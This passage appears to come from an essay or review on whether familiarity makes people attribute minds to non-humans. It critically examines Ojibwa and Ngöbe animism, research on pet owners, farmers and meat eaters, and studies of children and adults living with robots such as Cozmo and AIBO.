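Hallowell recorded an incident in which people with similar experience of thunder interpreted it differently. One of his informants once sat in a tent with an old man and his wife during a thunderstorm. After a clap of thunder, the old man asked her, "Did you hear what was said?" She replied that she hadn't caught it. The informant, whom Hallowell describes as acculturated, did not realize at first that they were talking about the thunder. All three had presumably heard thunder every summer of their lives, but the couple had also learned that Thunder Birds sometimes speak, so they could take a clap of thunder as a remark they had missed.

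Teaching also affects which reports people accept. A boy of about twelve ran out of his tent in a severe storm and saw a strange bird lying on the rocks. He was sure it was a Thunder Bird. His elders doubted him, because hardly anyone sees one with their own eyes, and believed him only when a man who had dreamed of Thunder Birds confirmed his description.

Ordinary contact may do little to correct such a belief once people hold it. Thunder in the Ojibwa region starts in April, peaks in July and ends by October, and the summer birds come and go in the same months, so every year the timing fits the belief that thunder comes from birds. Hallowell tried several times to explain lightning to his Ojibwa friends as a natural phenomenon, but admits that he had no effect on their beliefs.

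Experiments on plants come closer to separating the two causes. In a 2017 publication, the psychologists bethany ojalehto and Douglas Medin, with colleagues, compared American college students with Ngöbe people, an Indigenous group in Panama. The researchers asked both groups what plants would do in various situations and which capacities plants have. Both groups expected plants to act towards goals, but the Ngöbe were more likely to credit plants with the capacities behind intentional action. In a second experiment, the researchers asked about behaviour that botanists have only recently documented, such as plants signalling to each other and favouring their kin. The Ngöbe were also more likely to expect this behaviour.

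So people can agree about what a plant does but disagree about whether it is an agent. The researchers suggest that the American students and the Ngöbe have different ideas of what an agent is. The students looked for a mind inside the plant, whereas the Ngöbe required only that it interact and communicate with other things. If that is right, a Ngöbe "yes" and an American "no" contradict each other less than they seem to, and neither is strong evidence about whether people think a plant can feel pain.

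The comparison still does not show whether teaching or contact produced the difference. Most Ngöbe in rural communities farm and use forest plants, and most college students do not, so the groups differ in contact as well as teaching. To separate the two, researchers would need groups with similar contact but different traditions. Medin and colleagues compared two such groups of expert fishermen in Wisconsin, one from the Menominee, a Native American people, and one from the majority population. Both groups fished for the same species and knew them about equally well. When sorting the fish, the Menominee relied more on habitat and how species live together, while the others relied more on biological kind and which fish were worth catching. This suggests that how people organize what they know depends more on teaching than on contact, but the sorting task did not measure whether anyone saw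 a mind in a fish.

The old man's answer about stones suggests how the two causes may fit together. Ojibwa teaching held that a stone could be alive, and what people had seen determined which stones they considered alive. A bear hunt recounted by a man named Birchstick follows the same pattern. He had fired at a bear and missed, and it reached him before he could reload. He held it off with the butt of his gun and remembered his father telling him that a bear always understands what people say to it. He told the bear to go away if it wanted to live, and it let go of the gun and left. The encounter must have strengthened his belief that bears understand people, but without his father's advice he would probably have seen it only as a lucky escape.

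This evidence suggests that contact alone rarely leads people to see a new kind of thing as a person. Contact seems to matter where people have already learned that things of that kind might be persons, and there it helps them single out particular individuals and makes those individuals more vivid to them. The evidence consists largely of stories that people told because a stone had moved or a bear had left. Nobody has counted the times when people watched a stone that didn't move or spoke to a bear that didn't leave.

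### How literally to take such talk

Perhaps none of these people means what the anthropologists think they mean. Many people tell a computer that it hates them without meaning it literally. Informants may also adjust a story for a visitor. Hallowell noticed that Birchstick had mentioned his father's advice for Hallowell's benefit and would have left it out if he had been talking to another Ojibwa. In a later article, Willerslev described Yukaghir hunters who made fun of the spirits they supposedly depended on, and he warned anthropologists against taking animism more seriously than its practitioners do.

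In another comment on Bird-David's article, the anthropologist Alan Sandstrom complained that she writes as if the Nayaka were "of one mind", and asked whether none of them disputed the accepted view. The criticism is fair, but Hallowell's records help answer it for the Ojibwa, since they contain a good deal of doubt. Besides the elders who did not believe the boy, one informant told Hallowell that he did not believe a woman who claimed that the North Wind had fathered one of her children. This doubt is some evidence that people meant such statements literally, since they would have little reason to question whether a figure of speech was true.

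The casualness of the talk is also evidence. The old man in the tent thought somebody had spoken and wanted to know whether his wife had heard. He was not performing for an anthropologist or making a point about nature. Jokes are harder to interpret, because people also make fun of other humans without doubting that they exist.

Others accept that people mean it when they call animals, plants and objects persons, but say they are wrong. Stewart Guthrie, an American anthropologist, argues that treating an uncertain shape as alive is a sensible bet, because a person who mistakes a boulder for a bear loses little, while the opposite mistake may be fatal. On this view, animism is a by-product of a good policy. Bird-David replies that people talk this way most about things they have no doubt about, such as the car they love or the plants they grow. This is a good objection to Guthrie's account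 of when people see life in things, and it suggests that familiarity sometimes increases such talk, but it doesn't show that people are right to treat a car as a person.

In *The Relative Native* (2020), a collection of his essays, Viveiros de Castro discusses the claim that peccaries, a kind of wild pig, are human. He argues that an anthropologist who hears this should work out what "human" would have to mean for people to say it, not ask whether to believe it. This is good advice for understanding Amazonian thought, but it is less useful for finding out whether a peccary can suffer, because a concept can be coherent and still be wrong about the animal.

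The most useful way to study the effects of familiarity is to separate belief, reaction and moral standing, as with the woman and her robotic puppy. Hallowell did this by writing that Duck treated a stone as a person and declining to say what Duck believed about it. Ethnographers can readily see how people act and what they think they owe, but can rarely check a belief apart from the talk and behaviour that suggested it.

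### Fieldwork with machines

Anthropologists have begun similar fieldwork with people who use AI. Cearns (2026) summarizes some of it in *Artificial intelligence*, including her own research on romantic relationships with AI companions. Users often told her that they were "training" their partner. They also said that the relationship had changed them, for example in how they became attached to others or understood themselves. People train dogs and apprentices as well as software, so the word doesn't show what they took the companion to be. Their remarks suggest that the relationship developed through repeated interaction, much as Bird-David describes. But these users had already heard a great deal about machines that might think or love, at least from films, so they too had been taught something about such machines before using one.

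White and Katsuno reported in 2023 that a robot in Kyoto delivers Buddhist teachings, and that its lack of human nature is part of the message. It says it can free itself from worldly attachment more easily than people can. A visitor could accept it as a teacher, and perhaps feel he owed it some respect, because he thought it wanted nothing. The tradition gives the robot a place among persons before the visitor encounters it. A priest gave robot dogs a similar place when he chanted for their spirits at a memorial service in 2018, though their owners had already known them for years.

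Fieldwork on AI companions is also more prone to selection bias than Hallowell's was. He could talk to the man who disbelieved the story about the North Wind as well as the man who said he had seen a stone roll, because he was not looking only for people who had such stories. An anthropologist who studies romances with machines is unlikely to meet someone who tried an AI companion for a week, found it tedious and deleted it, because that person does not join a community of users.

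## Studies of people who live and work with animals

Animals are better than stones or spirits for testing the effects of familiarity. Most people accept that many animals can feel, but people differ greatly in how well they know them, from vets who have handled thousands of dogs to people who have never touched one. Biologists also know enough about dogs to say that some beliefs about them are wrong.

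Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, review research in which people readily regard dogs as sentient but hesitate over pigs, although pigs show comparable signs of emotion and social life. Familiarity could explain the difference, since most people know more dogs than pigs, but so could the fact that most people eat pigs. Gradidge (2022), in *The Effect of Species on Perceptions of Animals*, considers familiarity as one possible cause of the gap, along with an animal's status as a pet or a source of profit. Familiar animals tend to be pets and unfamiliar ones sources of profit, so the most informative people to study are those who know animals well and use them anyway.

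### Pet owners

Psychologists call the general belief that animals think and feel "belief in animal mind". In *Attitudes Towards Animal Use and Belief in Animal Mind*, Knight, Vrij and colleagues (2004) measured it in 96 adults they stopped in a shopping precinct and at ferry terminals in Portsmouth, England. Participants rated how much they agreed with four statements, including that most animals have a range of feelings and that most are more like computer programs, acting on instinct without awareness. They also said whether they kept a pet and what they thought of six uses of animals, including medical experiments and circuses.

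Citing Allport's contact hypothesis, the researchers predicted that people with more experience of animals would be less willing to support such uses. But the 63 pet owners were about as willing as everyone else, and their belief in animal mind did not reliably differ either (the correlation with pet ownership was −0.13, not statistically significant). Age was the only characteristic that correlated with belief, with older people scoring somewhat higher (0.28). People who saw more mind in animals were less willing to support each of the six uses, with correlations between −0.46 and −0.53.

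This is weak evidence that pets make no difference. The average belief score was already 5.77 out of 7, so owning a pet could not have raised it much. The statements concerned "most animals", so someone who was sure that their dog gets jealous may have been thinking of other animals, such as wasps, when they answered. The study also made no distinction between owning a goldfish and living closely with a dog. As the researchers acknowledge, a sample of this size can easily miss a modest relationship.

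Morris, Lesley and Knight (2012), in *Belief in animal mind*, asked 200 people about 16 emotions in three kinds of animal. The animals were dogs, horses and rodents, and the emotions ranged from joy and fear to guilt and grief, according to Shapiro and Church, in *Familiarity And The Animal Mind*. People who had kept a species always reported more emotions for it than those who had not. People who had kept only other kinds of animal reported fewer emotions than those who had kept the species, but more than those who had never kept any animal, as the National Canine Research Council's *Study shows owners and non-owners recognize animal emotions* explains. People who had never lived with an animal reported far fewer emotions for every species, though they still attributed some to each.

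This is roughly what we would expect if people learn about an animal's feelings by living with it and then apply some of what they learn to other species. But people who had kept more than one animal reported no more emotions than those who had kept one. Perhaps people learn most of what there is to learn from their first animal. Or people who keep animals may already differ from those who never do, in which case they need not have learned anything from the animal.

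People who attribute more emotions to animals are also not necessarily more accurate. In *Does owning a companion animal influence the belief that animals experience emotions*, Walker, McGrath and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,000 members of the public and found that pet owners were more likely to believe that some animals grieve. But they also reported that the public's belief in animal grief seems to go beyond the current scientific evidence. An owner who attributes all 16 emotions to her hamster, including shame and pride, would get the highest possible score on a questionnaire like that of Morris and colleagues, but she may well be wrong about several of those emotions.

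### Children who raise goldfish and rabbits

In 1990, the Japanese psychologist Kayoko Inagaki tested whether caring for one animal changes how children reason about others. She compared kindergarteners who had raised goldfish at home for a long time with children of the same age who had never raised an animal. According to *Young Children's Personifying and Vitalistic Biology* (Inagaki and Hatano, 1994), the two groups knew about the same amount about animals in general, but the children who had raised goldfish knew much more about goldfish.

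Inagaki then asked about a frog, an animal none of the children had raised. The children with goldfish used what they knew about their fish to work out what a frog would do. When asked whether a baby frog could stay the same size forever, one of them said it couldn't, because the goldfish had been small and now they were big. In a follow-up with 20 children in each group, those with goldfish were also more likely to say that goldfish have properties such as a heart, and that most of the animals biologically closer to humans than goldfish have them too.

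Caring for a fish seemed to change how children thought about other animals. But the questions were about hearts, growth and excretion, and a child can learn that a frog has a heart without wondering whether it gets frightened. The result is more relevant to the theory that people start from what they know about humans when they explain something non-human. The children with goldfish could also start from what they knew about their fish, but they still often compared the frog with a person.

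*Comparing the Effect of Animal-Rearing Education in Japan with Conventional Animal-Assisted Education* (Nakajima, 2017) describes another Japanese study, in which Fujisaki observed 133 preschoolers who looked after rabbits at their kindergarten. Among the five- and six-year-olds, those who spent longer with the rabbits knew more about rabbit biology and also treated the rabbits more like people. University students and the children's parents treated rabbits like people even more than the children did, so the tendency was not just a childish mistake that knowledge would correct. Time with the rabbits may not have caused these differences among the children, since a child who is fond of rabbits will probably visit them more, learn more about them and chat to them more. Fujisaki also had no comparison group without rabbits.

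### Farms and laboratories

A stockman may spend more hours with cattle in a year than most pet owners spend with their dogs, and then send the cattle to slaughter. The sociologist Rhoda Wilkie interviewed people in north-east Scotland who breed, sell, fatten and kill livestock, and described her findings in *Livestock/Deadstock* (2010). Few of them thought of the animals as mere things. Wilkie calls livestock "sentient commodities" because the people who handle them have to treat them both as feeling creatures and as goods with a price. Farmers need to notice when a cow is in pain, because it may die if they don't.

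People varied in how close they let themselves get to their animals. Those who bred animals and kept the same cows for years tended to be more attached than those who fattened them for a few months, and people involved in slaughter were the most detached. Hobby farmers did not depend on the income, so they could afford to keep an animal for its own sake. In a commercial herd, attachment usually began when something made one animal stand out. For example, a lamb is harder to send to market after a farmer has bottle-fed it.

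The American sociologist Arnold Arluke did fieldwork in biomedical laboratories in the 1980s. He found that staff usually identified animals by number and spoke of "sacrificing" them. Newcomers who grew fond of an animal and then lost it to an experiment learned to hold back their affection for later animals. But staff made pets of a few animals, gave them names, played with them and sometimes kept them out of experiments.

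Avoiding names probably works because a name leads people to think of an animal as an individual with a history. The description of John may have had the same effect in Rai and colleagues' experiment on hurting a stranger for money. When a rat has only a number, a technician can weigh it and record the result without thinking of it that way. Technicians can keep their distance like this without believing that the rat feels nothing. Hunters who believe an elk has a point of view can likewise still shoot it.

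Questionnaires suggest that some people who use animals see less mind in them. Knight, Vrij and colleagues (2009), in *Science versus Human Welfare*, compared 372 scientists, animal welfarists and laypeople. The welfarists believed more strongly in the minds of all 13 kinds of animal in the survey, while the scientists thought only some of the 13 had even a moderate capacity for thought and feeling, according to Faunalytics' *Science Versus Human Welfare*. Laypeople came in between. The scientists may have been protecting themselves from guilt, and they may also have known more about the nervous systems of the simpler animals. Being a scientist is also a poor measure of how much time someone has spent with live animals.

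What a species means to people may depend on why they have contact with it. PsyPost's *Caring for pets linked to greater empathy in men* describes research in which farmers, asked about their animals, stressed practical, work-related dealings with them. Any dogs they owned were working dogs. The researcher suspected that working dogs may not act as ambassadors for other animals, as pet dogs seem to.

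### Animals that people eat

Most people who eat beef also say they dislike harming animals. The discomfort of acting against one's beliefs is called dissonance in psychology. People can reduce it by changing the belief, and a meat eater might do so by deciding that cows don't feel very much.

Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat*, tested this idea in Australia. In their first study, 63 students who ate meat rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities from Gray and colleagues' survey, such as pain, fear and planning, and said whether they would eat each animal. The more willing they were to eat an animal, the less mind they tended to see in it (correlation of −0.42 across animals). This fits the theory, but people may simply avoid eating animals they think are clever.

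In the second study, an experiment, sixty-six meat eaters saw pictures of a cow and a sheep standing in grass. They read that one would move to another paddock to graze, and that the other would go to an abattoir and be sold as meat in supermarkets. On average, they rated the mental capacities of the grazing animal at 4.30 on a seven-point scale, and those of the animal bound for slaughter at 4.08. In a third study, people who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards attributed less mind to food animals, and those who did so felt less bad.

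Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two studies with 959 meat eaters. The correlation was almost the same (−0.45), and the effect in the experiment was a little smaller (0.30 standard deviations, against 0.40). The result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but a larger sample does not fix a flaw in the experiment's design. Participants always read about the grazing animal first and the slaughtered one last, and Jacobs and colleagues describe the same order. If people give slightly lower ratings the second time they fill in a long list, whatever the animal, the order would account for part of the difference.

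An earlier experiment avoids this problem. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, had participants eat either dried beef or dried nuts before judging a cow. Eating beef lowered the moral status people gave the cow, but only indirectly affected the mental states they attributed to it. So people may first decide that they owe the cow less, then adjust their view of its mind.

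These studies show that people have a motive to see less mind in an animal they use, and that the motive can act within minutes. They are not evidence about familiarity itself, because the participants were mostly students and internet users who had probably never looked after a cow. A stockman has the same motive, but he also sees every day that his cattle get frightened. Wilkie's interviews suggest that stockmen usually accept what they see, despite any wish to deny it, and cope by keeping their distance. But she recorded what people told her, and farmers have reasons not to sound callous when they talk to a sociologist.

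Attachment seems most likely to last when a person can tell an animal apart from the rest, keeps it for years, and does not have to kill it or earn a living from its death. Pets meet all these conditions, and some breeding cows and favourite laboratory animals meet most of them. Broiler chickens meet none, since they are kept in sheds of thousands for a few weeks and then slaughtered for meat.

### Field scientists and the question of accuracy

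The American primatologist Barbara Smuts spent years following wild baboons in East Africa, which she described in *Encounters with Animal Minds* (2001). At first the baboons fled from her. She had been trained to stay neutral and ignore them, but baboons do not ignore one another, and they seemed to find it unsettling when she did. She made more progress by learning their manners. When a baboon gave her a look that meant she was too close, she moved away, and gradually the troop let her walk among them.

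Smuts also got better at predicting the baboons. When a storm approached, they liked to keep feeding until the last possible moment before running for shelter. For months she wanted to leave much too early. Then one day she knew when it was time, and the troop moved at the same time as she did.

By the end Smuts regarded individual baboons as persons with whom she had relationships. Her success with the storms is weak evidence that she was right about this, because she could have learned to predict the troop's behavior without taking any view of how the rain felt to the baboons. Her memory is also an unreliable record of how often she predicted correctly, because the day she got it right makes a better story than the days she didn't. The baboons had changed too. Animals that no longer fear an observer behave more naturally around her, so the baboons may have become easier to read while Smuts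 was getting better at reading them.

One way to separate accuracy from attachment is to check whether the knowledge helps someone who has no attachment to the animal. The psychologist Donald Hebb reported in 1946 that staff at the Yerkes laboratories had spent two years trying to describe chimpanzees' temperaments without words for emotions. They produced a nearly endless record of separate acts and could find no order in it. When they instead described a chimpanzee in terms of emotions and attitudes, a newcomer could use the description to handle the animal safely. The newcomer had no bond with the chimpanzee, so the description must have captured something real about how it would behave. Smuts's published data on which baboons groomed and sat with each other pass a similar test, since other scientists can check them.

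Familiarity can also leave a mistake in place for years, such as the belief that dogs look guilty because they have misbehaved. In 2009 the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz had owners leave the room after forbidding their dogs to eat a treat. She controlled whether each dog got the treat, and sometimes misled the owner about it. The dogs looked guilty mostly when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat. The owners knew the look well, but in ordinary life they had never been able to see that a dog they believed was guilty was innocent.

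Field scientists and dog owners thus seem to become more accurate about the things their animals' behavior regularly tests. For example, someone who misjudges when a baboon will charge faces immediate consequences. Wrong guesses about whether it feels pride have no such consequences, so long contact could make people more confident about these questions without making them more accurate. A questionnaire that only counts how many mental states people attribute to animals can't distinguish greater confidence from greater accuracy.

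### Who chooses to live with animals

People who already think that animals have rich inner lives are more likely to want a dog, and this alone could produce the difference between owners and non-owners that Morris and colleagues found. The direction of cause is also unclear for diet. *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern*, by Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues, found that vegetarians and vegans see more mind than meat eaters do in most categories of animal, not only in those that people eat. If meat eaters saw less mind in animals only to justify eating them, the gap should appear mainly for animals such as cows and pigs. A gap across most categories suggests that some people see more mind in animals generally, and that this is one reason they stopped eating them.

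On farms and in laboratories, selection can work in the opposite direction. A technician who can't stop thinking about the rats' fear will probably look for another job, so after ten years the people who remain are those who could bear it. If they see less mind in rats than the public does, the work may not have changed their view.

Researchers often try to correct for selection by adjusting for income, family size and similar differences. That helps only if they have also measured what people believed about animals before they got one. Following people over time is better. *Impact of pet ownership in early childhood* follows children with and without pets up to the age of seven or eight, but it measures their mental health. A similar study could ask people about animal minds before they get their first pet and again a year later. An even better test would be for an animal shelter with more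 applicants than dogs to draw lots to decide who gets a dog now and who waits. Everyone in the comparison would want a dog, so wanting one could not explain a difference between the groups.

The closest thing to this so far is a study by Maruyama and colleagues, reviewed by Nakajima, in Japanese schools, where children do not choose whether their class keeps guinea pigs. The study included 853 pupils from nine schools. Some classes kept two or three guinea pigs for 11 months, and others kept none. Empathy for animals improved more in fourth and fifth graders with guinea pigs than in those without, but the animals made no significant difference among second and third graders.

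Nakajima and colleagues followed 768 fourth graders at 12 schools and rated how well the schools that kept rabbits and chickens looked after them. At some of the badly rated schools, security guards fed the animals at weekends, and pupils wore gloves and masks to clean the hutches. Sympathy for animals held up or improved more where the care was good. This agrees with the evidence on human groups that the quality of contact matters, but the groups already differed at the start, and keen teachers may explain both the better care and the pupils' sympathy. Each group that kept animals included only three or four schools, so one unusual school could have a large influence on the results.

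These school studies account for a child's own choice to be around animals better than any survey of pet owners does, but they measured sympathy rather than whether children believe animals have minds.

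## Studies of people who live with robots

Robots allow a cleaner test of familiarity than pets. Researchers can buy hundreds of the same model, question people who have never encountered one, and leave the robots in their homes for weeks. They can't give hundreds of families a dog just to study what the children come to believe about dogs. However, most robots in these studies could do far less than a dog.

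### A robot in 342 Dutch homes

In *How Does Children's Anthropomorphism of a Social Robot Develop Over Time?*, Kühne, Peter and colleagues (2024) followed 342 Dutch children aged 8 and 9. In autumn 2019 each family received a Cozmo, a toy-like robot that resembles a small bulldozer. Cozmo has a screen for a face and can look happy or angry. It makes speech-like sounds and plays simple games using a tablet.

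The children answered the same questions six times. The first time, they had seen only a 26-second video in which Cozmo moved a cube and rolled up to the camera. They answered again after half an hour of play, then four more times at intervals of about two weeks. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that Cozmo does what it wants, can be happy and angry, knows that it is a robot, and can think for itself. The researchers averaged the four ratings into an anthropomorphism score.

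They also grouped children whose scores followed similar paths over time, and settled on two groups. The figures below for each group come from the curves they fitted.

| When the children answered | All children | Group of 266 | Group of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Cozmo arrived | 2.88 | 3.10 | 2.14 |
| After half an hour of play | 3.42 | 3.63 | 2.71 |
| About two weeks later | 3.43 | 3.66 | 2.61 |
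| About four weeks later | 3.28 | 3.57 | 2.25 |
| About six weeks later | 3.24 | 3.57 | 2.12 |
| About eight weeks later | 3.22 | 3.55 | 2.10 |

The average rose by about half a point after the children had played with Cozmo, held steady for two weeks and then fell by about a fifth of a point. The three-phase model of Lemaignan and colleagues predicts an early peak and a partial decline, though they expected people to get used to a robot within days. In the larger group the score stayed well above its starting level, while in the smaller group it fell back to where it began. These are averages, so some of the 266 children may have ended below where they started. A model with four groups fitted the data better, but one of those groups contained only 16 children, and the researchers preferred the model with fewer groups.

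The initial rise is hard to attribute to familiarity. Before the first questionnaire, the children had only watched a short clip of Cozmo. Half an hour later, they had seen it look at them, lose a game and act cross about losing. They had seen many more cues that suggest a mind, but the robot was still new to them. The finding that most children stayed "above their starting level" depends on measuring that level after only a clip. If they had met Cozmo briefly before the first questionnaire, the starting level might have been higher and the later scores might have looked like a decline.

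The study had no control group, so the decline may not be due to living with a robot. Children who answer the same questions six times may get bored or answer more cautiously, even without a robot at home. More than 200 other children had answered the first questionnaire but were not in the panel, and the researchers could have questioned them again for comparison. They also did not ask the children in the panel to keep playing with the robot after the first half-hour. A boy who put Cozmo in a cupboard in the third week had owned it for as long as a girl who played with it every day, but had much less contact with it.

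Only one of the four statements concerns feeling, and a child could agree that Cozmo "can be happy and angry" just because its screen shows happy and angry faces. We can't tell from the single score whether the children began to doubt Cozmo's feelings or its ability to think. In the two rounds after the robot arrived, the four answers were not very consistent with one another (a reliability of about 0.57, where researchers usually want at least 0.7). Kühne and colleagues suspect that the children were still deciding what Cozmo was.

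Children who had seen real robots more often on television, online or in print were more likely to belong to the larger group. Seeing robots without meeting them may have raised the children's expectations, since news reports tend to stress how much robots can do. But children who already find robots lifelike may look for more programmes about them.

The researchers also used parents' answers to test two ideas from Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's three-factor theory. Neither a child's frustration at not understanding things nor her difficulty in making friends predicted which group she belonged to. This is only mild evidence against the theory, because a girl with no friends at school may have plenty of company at home. A child who hates not understanding things might also see a good deal of mind in Cozmo at first and then quickly lose that impression, a pattern that fits neither group.

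### Changes that cancel out

Smaller studies have less consistent results. Kühne and colleagues describe one by Michaelis and Mutlu, in which 12 children aged 10 to 12 took home a reading robot called Minnie for two weeks. Two children attributed emotions and personality to Minnie after the first meeting, and nine did two weeks later. The number who spoke of it as a companion rose from seven to ten. But the number who described it as aware or alive fell from twelve to eight, and the number who described it in human terms fell from eleven to six.

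With only 12 children, these numbers are uncertain, but the combination makes sense. A child can learn that Minnie is a machine and also come to see it as one that gets excited about a story. A questionnaire that averaged those answers into one score might have shown no change.

Averages can also hide differences between children. Van den Berghe and colleagues questioned 104 five-year-olds before and after seven language lessons with NAO, a small humanoid robot, spread over three weeks. On average, the children saw about as much humanity in NAO at the end as at the start, but scores fell for 35 children and rose for 25. Some of these changes are probably noise, since five-year-olds can answer the same question differently each time. The drop was larger among younger children, and boys' scores fell while girls' did not. Among the slightly older children in the Dutch panel, though, neither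 age nor sex predicted how scores changed.

Adults' impressions of a robot seem to change little as they get used to it. In *Likable or Intelligent?* (2025), people used either the humanoid robot Pepper or a character on a screen for eight weeks of health monitoring. Ratings of how humanlike each seemed were somewhat lower at the end, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review, includes a study in which people played a game with a robot in three sessions. They formed their impression of the robot within the first two minutes and hardly revised it afterwards.

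People's behaviour towards a robot can change much more than these ratings do. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) describes a trial by Kanda and colleagues in which a humanoid robot spent nine weeks in an elementary school. The children were wildly excited at first and played with it less as the weeks passed. By the eighth week they treated it as an ordinary member of the class, and they made an information board about its character. Someone who had only counted how often they played with the robot would have concluded that they were coming to see it as just an object.

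### Brain responses before and after five days with Cozmo

People may not notice or admit that a robot has begun to matter to them. Cross, Riddoch and colleagues (2019), in *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socialising with a robot*, therefore looked for a change in the brain. They scanned 26 students at Bangor University in Wales, lent each of them a Cozmo robot for five days, and scanned them again. In the scanner, the students watched ten-second videos of an actress or a Cozmo with wires attached to the head. When a red light came on, the actress or robot reacted as if to a painful or pleasant electric current, although there was no current. In one of the pain videos, Cozmo rolled sharply backwards, tilted its eyes down and raised its arms.

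The method relies on repetition suppression, the tendency of a brain region to respond less when the same thing is repeated. Researchers can use this to test whether a region processes two things in the same way. Suppose a student sees the actress wince and then sees Cozmo recoil. If a region processes human pain and robot pain in the same way, its response to Cozmo should be weaker than usual. If it processes them separately, the response should stay strong.

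Before collecting the data, the researchers publicly registered their prediction that this carry-over between human and robot would grow after five days with Cozmo. They looked at seven brain regions that tend to respond when people see others in pain, and found no increase. The students' brains did not respond more strongly to the robot's pain either. The only change in these regions was in the opposite direction, with activity in an area that helps process touch increasing less for the robot than for the actress. When the students rated how much they felt they overlapped with the robot on a seven-point scale, the typical answer was 3 both before and after the five days.

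Contact with a robot may still affect empathy. By the usual calculation, a before-and-after comparison of 26 people has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of a little over half a standard deviation. The result therefore makes a large and consistent shift unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a change as small as the later decline among the Dutch children, which was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The students also spent only about three hours with Cozmo on average, and six of them spent less than two, though leaving those six out did not alter the result. The study had no comparison group without a robot, so an effect of seeing the same videos twice could have masked an effect of the contact.

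Researchers also disagree about what activity in these regions means. Some think it reflects empathy, while others think the regions respond to anything striking, painful or not. The students also filled in questionnaires on anthropomorphism, which might have been more revealing, but the team collected those answers for a different project and did not analyse them with the scans.

In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) showed 39 adults photographs of human and robot faces, some pierced by a needle, while measuring blood flow at the front of the brain. The responses to human and robot pain did not differ significantly, although the participants rated the two differently. The researchers did not vary how well the participants knew the robots. If the brain responses were alike from the start, familiarity could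 do little to make them more alike, but a study of 39 people could also have missed a difference.

Longer contact might have a larger effect. Tanaka and colleagues put a small humanoid robot in a classroom of toddlers for five months. Cross and colleagues later reported that the toddlers came to touch the robot, look after it and play with it much as they did with each other, but Zhao and McEwen reported that interest faded and that some children ignored it after about two months. The two accounts may describe different parts of the study, because the researchers at one point reprogrammed the robot to repeat a few restricted routines. If the toddlers lost interest then, the robot's behaviour mattered more than the length of contact.

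### Gambling for a robot

Abubshait, McDonald and Wiese (2021), in *Examining Social Cognition with Embodied Robots*, varied the amount of contact, which had been the same for all the students in Wales. They recruited 60 people in the United States and analysed data from 51. One group played an electronic memory game and had no contact with Cozmo beyond an introduction, another played with Cozmo for 20 minutes, and a third took it home and played with it for at least 20 minutes a day until the fifth day.

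Everyone then gambled by choosing between two coloured squares, one of which won 60 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. They played half the rounds for a gift card for themselves and half for upgrades for Cozmo, such as new batteries. The researchers measured how quickly people learned to pick the better square. Earlier research suggests that people respond more strongly to wins for themselves than for a stranger, and that the gap disappears when the other person is a friend. If five days had made Cozmo something like a friend, the group that took it home should have shown the smallest gap.

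The people who had lived with Cozmo were the only group that learned faster when playing for themselves than when playing for the robot. The researchers suggest that the robot's rewards may have lost value as the novelty wore off. These people had just given the robot back and would never see the new batteries, which may have mattered too. People who had played with Cozmo for 20 minutes learned most slowly overall, whether they were playing for themselves or for Cozmo, perhaps because they were still excited.

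The study had fewer than 20 people in each group, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It is also at best indirect evidence about whether people see a mind in the robot. A man may care less about winning batteries for Cozmo because he has decided it feels nothing, because he is bored with it, or because he would rather have the gift card.

### Soldiers, robot dogs and a retired reading robot

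Some people outside the laboratory have cared about robots for years. Bomb-disposal soldiers use remote-controlled robots for work they would otherwise have to do by hand. Chin, Haring and Kim (2023) mention in *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications* that soldiers describe a damaged robot as "injured" and say that a destroyed one "died". The researcher Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 bomb-disposal personnel about their robots. Some had named their robot and felt angry or sad when they lost it, but they were also clear that it was a tool.

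These robots have little about them to suggest feeling. They have no face and don't express emotions, and the soldiers know that a person controls every movement. But a robot has stood between the soldiers and an explosion, perhaps many times, and that could easily make them attached to it, much as a climber may be fond of an old rope.

Sony began selling AIBO, a robot dog built to seem alive, in 1999. When it stopped supporting the early models, some owners in Japan held funerals and memorial services for them. These services don't prove that the owners thought their dogs could feel, since a service can also express gratitude or mark the end of a part of someone's life. Japanese temples and shrines also hold services for dolls and worn-out sewing needles, and few of those who attend are likely to think that a needle suffers. Some AIBO owners let a repair firm take parts from their dogs afterwards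 to keep others running, much as a family might agree to organ donation or give away a dead man's tools.

Owners' own words are better evidence of what they believed. In 2003 Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Jennifer Hagman analysed 6,438 messages from online forums about AIBO. About 60 per cent of the members described it as having mental states of some kind, and about as many described a social bond with it. Forum members are enthusiasts, so the share who saw a mind in AIBO was probably lower among all owners. But even these enthusiasts rarely wrote that it deserved respect or had rights.

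*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that people become attached to objects and to celebrities who have never heard of them. It also distinguishes attachment, which involves seeking closeness, from caregiving, which involves looking after another. Someone who charges a robot every night may be acting as a caregiver without believing that the robot would suffer if its battery ran out.

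In 2021, a group of families with children aged 3 to 6 took in a reading robot for several months. Zhao and McEwen interviewed 19 of the families four years later, when the children had long outgrown its lessons, and 18 still had it. Some families had made it a keepsake, some used it for something else, such as playing music, and some had passed it on with a small ceremony. Parents also keep a child's first shoes, so keeping the robot is better evidence of what it meant to the family than of what anyone thought it felt.

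Sadness at losing a robot can also be about other people. *Living with a robot at home* describes a resident in a Canadian study who said, after the robot was removed, "I have a friend and he left", and added that the robot had been a way of seeing people. Another resident, who had also used the robot for video visits with his family, said he would simply use the telephone by his bed instead.

The reason someone is sorry is therefore more informative than how sorry she is. An owner who misses her AIBO is thinking about her own loss, while one who worries that the last repair hurt it is thinking about the robot. Zhao and McEwen mention documented cases of people who refused to switch a robot off for fear of hurting it. This comes closer to believing that the robot can feel, though it may still be a passing reaction that they would disown if asked.

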